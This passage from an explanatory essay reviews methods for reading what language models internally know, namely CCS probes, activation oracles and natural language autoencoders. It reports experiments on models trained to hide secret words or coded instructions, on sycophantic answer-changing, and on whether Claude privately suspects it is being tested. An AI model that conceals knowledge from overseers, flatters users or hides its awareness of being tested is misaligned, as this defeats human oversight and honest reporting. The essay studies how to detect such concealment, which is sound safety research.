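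One reply is to do without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a direction in the model's internal state that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to a statement and *q* the probability it gives to the negation, the probe's loss is

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The formula does not use human opinions. Its left-hand term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and its right-hand term is small if the probe is confident.

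But a probe that reads off human opinions can also achieve a low CCS loss. In the hidden-theft case, a person who watches the screen might assign 99% probability to the diamond being there and 1% to its absence. A probe that reads off this belief has a loss of 0 + 0.01², or 0.0001. A probe that reads off the truth, with 1% for the diamond's presence and 99% for its absence, has the same loss. CCS therefore has the same weakness as ARC's consistency checks. It also can't tell which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to use labels to determine that.

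CCS didn't do very well in practice either. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, it recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, which is how its inventors meant it to be used. In its favour, it rarely ended up following the model's output.

Ordinary probes often gave the truth where Bob was mistaken, but most of Bob's mistakes are artificial, so most of these results don't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for common belief. Nobody believes that a sum is right when its first digit is one too high, so a probe for common belief would also agree with Alice. Real people do make the mistake about capitals, but the models had difficulty learning it. On that set, a probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.89 against the truth, compared with 0.93 for one trained on Alice's. That leaves almost no gap to recover, so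 this set provides the least evidence about whether probes follow human misconceptions.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, come closer to testing the objection. They took maths problems with one right and one wrong solution each, picked one of the two at random, and added a remark to the prompt that some character agreed with it, so the character's opinion was independent of the truth. They then used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to test CCS, several prompting methods, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. Performance fell, and it fell most for the added features that stood out most to the model.

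They also used statements from a political fact-checking site, each with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods picked out the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, and mixing methods that use easy labelled questions with methods that use no labels. Both approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

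This tests what the methods track, and they often tracked the wrong thing. The result supports Levinstein and Herrmann's suspicion but doesn't quite prove it, because a character's opinion in the prompt differs from the common belief a model absorbs from its training text. Canavan and colleagues name human beliefs as a feature that may stand out more than truth, but they tested features that were easier to control.

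A defender of probes could also argue that the model uses what the probe finds. Mallen and colleagues changed models' internal states along the directions that different probes had found. The output changed much more with directions from one simple method, which takes the difference between the average state for true statements and the average state for false ones. This is evidence that the direction influences the model's output, but a variable for what people believe could influence it too.

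Questions that most people get wrong but specialists get right might help distinguish truth from common belief. A probe whose answers matched the specialists' would not be reading common belief. It might still be reading specialist belief, which also appears in the model's training text. Ruling that out requires questions that specialists get wrong too.

### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers one question, such as whether a statement is true. ARC's reporter is supposed to answer any question in ordinary language, and some researchers now train language models to do something similar. Such a reader receives the activations of another model, called the target, and a question about them. Activations are the numbers that make up a model's internal state.

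A reader of this kind is itself a language model, so it can answer correctly without extracting the target's knowledge. It may have learned the answer in its own training, or it may recover the target's input text from the activations and answer from that. In either case its answer is unanchored, like the human simulator's in the stored-picture case.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that earlier tests couldn't exclude this. The tests used questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the target's input. A reader trained on activations from a Llama model was right 64% of the time, and so was the same Llama model given only the text and the question. With a Ministral model, text alone did better, at 68% against 61% for the reader.

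To test the source of the answers, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. The reader had never seen the biographies. In one version, each person's attributes fitted stereotypes about the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the last they made up the names and the attributes as well. These are the results for country of origin:

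| Biographies the target learned | Reader with activations | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled attributes | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well in the top row, where names suggested the answers. When names no longer suggested the answers, the reader was almost always wrong, although the target had learned the facts. The reader's answers about the shuffled biographies matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was reporting what one might guess from a name.

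Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, so that the reader knew about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report and would have scored zero. The trained reader answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even a guess would have drawn on the reader's own knowledge of those values.

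Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious attempt in *Activation Oracles*. They trained readers on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the given activations. They did this for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internal states. In another test, a Llama model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that type. In these tests, the target's output diverges from its internal state, which contains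 information the target has learned not to reveal.

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with shuffled biographies. They trained their oracles on the original model's activations, then applied them to a copy that had learned the biographies. Accuracy was about 14% on the openly available models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Neither the oracle's own knowledge nor the name in the prompt supplies these facts, so the improvement must come largely from the copy's internal state. This is among the clearest evidence from work on readers that some answers come from the right source.

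Most of the answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. A user who gets one correct answer from it therefore has little basis for knowing that the answer is correct.

### Keeping the text the same

With a language model, the equivalent of holding the predicted video fixed is to keep the words the same while changing the internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) did this with pairs of problems. One version gave all the necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left something out. The researchers collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the target model's reasoning about both versions.

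They gave the oracle the activations for the same fragment from each version and asked about missing information. It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. Judged by the condition that holds the video fixed, this oracle fails almost completely, as a human simulator would. This verdict assumes that the target's activations for those few words encode the difference between the versions. If they don't, even a perfect translator couldn't detect it.

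Another of their tests concerned why a model backtracks partway through a problem. They changed an earlier step in the target's reasoning so that it backtracked for a new reason, but kept the words at the point of backtracking the same. In one example, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 by algebra, and they rewrote the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed accordingly. But the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the words whose activations the oracle received. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those words.

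So the oracle's answers changed when the reason changed, but they did so because the nearby text changed with it. Similarly, while the camera works, the human simulator's answers depend on the diamond through what the camera shows. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, reports that the oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks where recovering the text couldn't help.

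Some results were positive. When Jakkli and colleagues nudged a target's internal state slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change but a language model that read only the output did not, so the oracle's answer can't have come from the text. When asked what a Chinese model was withholding about a censored topic, the persecution of Falun Gong, however, the oracle sometimes revealed more if the researchers gave it no activations. It had started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained the facts, and the extra training had loosened the censorship.

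In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) defend the method and try to repair it. They argue that the near-chance result on flattery, where the target changes its answer to suit the user, is largely a calibration problem. The oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, but they are less confident in that answer when "yes" is correct. On one such task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of at most 0.60 on their own version of the task. The two groups used different tasks, so the disagreement is still open.

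The repair is mainly better training questions. Bauer and colleagues split a target model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the later part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations, so an oracle that only recovers text should do worse in training. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435 after adjusting for guessing. They call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in convenience substantial.

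They also suggest asking the oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the questions. This would be useful to a user, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the right source, because an oracle that relies on a stereotype will give the same answer ten times.

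*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots in oracles, makes the same control stricter. One condition forces every target to produce the same neutral reply, whatever secret concept it has learned, so any information about the concept has to come from the internal state.

Starting the oracle as a copy of a model that already behaves badly creates a further difficulty. In a LessWrong post whose title begins *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, researchers trained oracles from two models that each already had an odd habit, and found that the oracles rarely identified it. Karvonen and colleagues had started from a version of the model that had not yet learned the secret. Outside a laboratory, a clean earlier version may not be available, especially if the unwanted behaviour arose early in training.

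### Descriptions that identify without being true

All these readers learn from questions whose answers came from people or other models, so they inherit the problem of labels. Natural Language Autoencoders avoid most of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, pairs two language models. One turns an activation *h* into an English description *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from *z* alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original activation and the rebuilt one, *ĥ*. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, but after that nobody has to say which descriptions are right.

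This replaces the direct incentive to say what a person would believe with an incentive to say whatever helps identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported part of the problem themselves. Their system's descriptions contain false statements about the text the target was reading, though these usually fit the text's theme. If the text mentions a dynasty, the description might name a king of that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text. Removing true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so they had expected training to reduce such errors, but it didn't. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction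 in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models, and the errors became more common as the reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses measurements to explain why reconstruction is a weak check. Changing one word-sized unit of a description turned the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, but the rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees away from the real one, about fourteen times as far. Changing one unit can make a true claim false, so the paper concludes that reconstruction "tracks wording, not truth". ARC had imagined a similar case, in which a predictor's state barely changes when someone inserts the word "not".

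The descriptions sometimes capture what the target is using. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the system's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions into activations, and shifted the target's state along the difference between them. The poem then ended differently about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house". This tests whether the described content has a role in the target, which is close to ARC's requirement that a feature contribute to the computation. But a description may contain a dozen claims, and confirming one doesn't confirm the others.

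### Experiments need an answer key

In every experiment that scored answers against the truth, the experimenters knew the truth. Mallen and colleagues say it isn't practical to work on questions that real experts find hard, because there would be nothing to measure progress against. Researchers instead use sandwiching. They choose questions that experts can answer, let the method learn only from weaker or deliberately limited labels, and then score the results against the experts' answers.

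The researchers used some of that knowledge in the methods themselves. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, they used Alice's labels to decide which end of its direction meant "true". This is a single yes-or-no choice, but the wrong one would turn an AUROC of 0.79 into 0.21. Canavan and colleagues likewise chose the end that gave the higher score. For the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question to the oracle and kept the one that did better on a separate set of examples with known answers. These are reasonable ways to find out what a method can do, but the owners of a SmartVault would have no correct labels for the plans that matter, so they couldn't make the same choices there.

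The bigger gap is between questions whose answers are withheld from the method and questions nobody can answer. A sandwiching experiment shows that a reporter can answer correctly where Bob, a weak model or a layperson would be wrong. But the strongest simulator ARC describes reasons as well as the best-informed people do, so it would match the experts' answers too. Experiments scored against those answers can't distinguish it from a translator.

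Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did study a question with no known answers, namely whether Claude suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. They acknowledge that they can't check this because nobody can observe the model's beliefs, so they predicted how their system's reports should vary. The system reported suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. They conclude that the system can identify suspicions the model doesn't express.

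The readings varied as they should if the system were reading the model's suspicion. They would also have varied that way if the system had recovered the text from the activations and used that text to classify the scene as a likely test or not. That would be the human simulator's method, applied to a transcript instead of a video. To rule out this explanation, someone would have to keep the transcript the same and change only the model's suspicion, which requires knowing which part of the model's internal state represents it.
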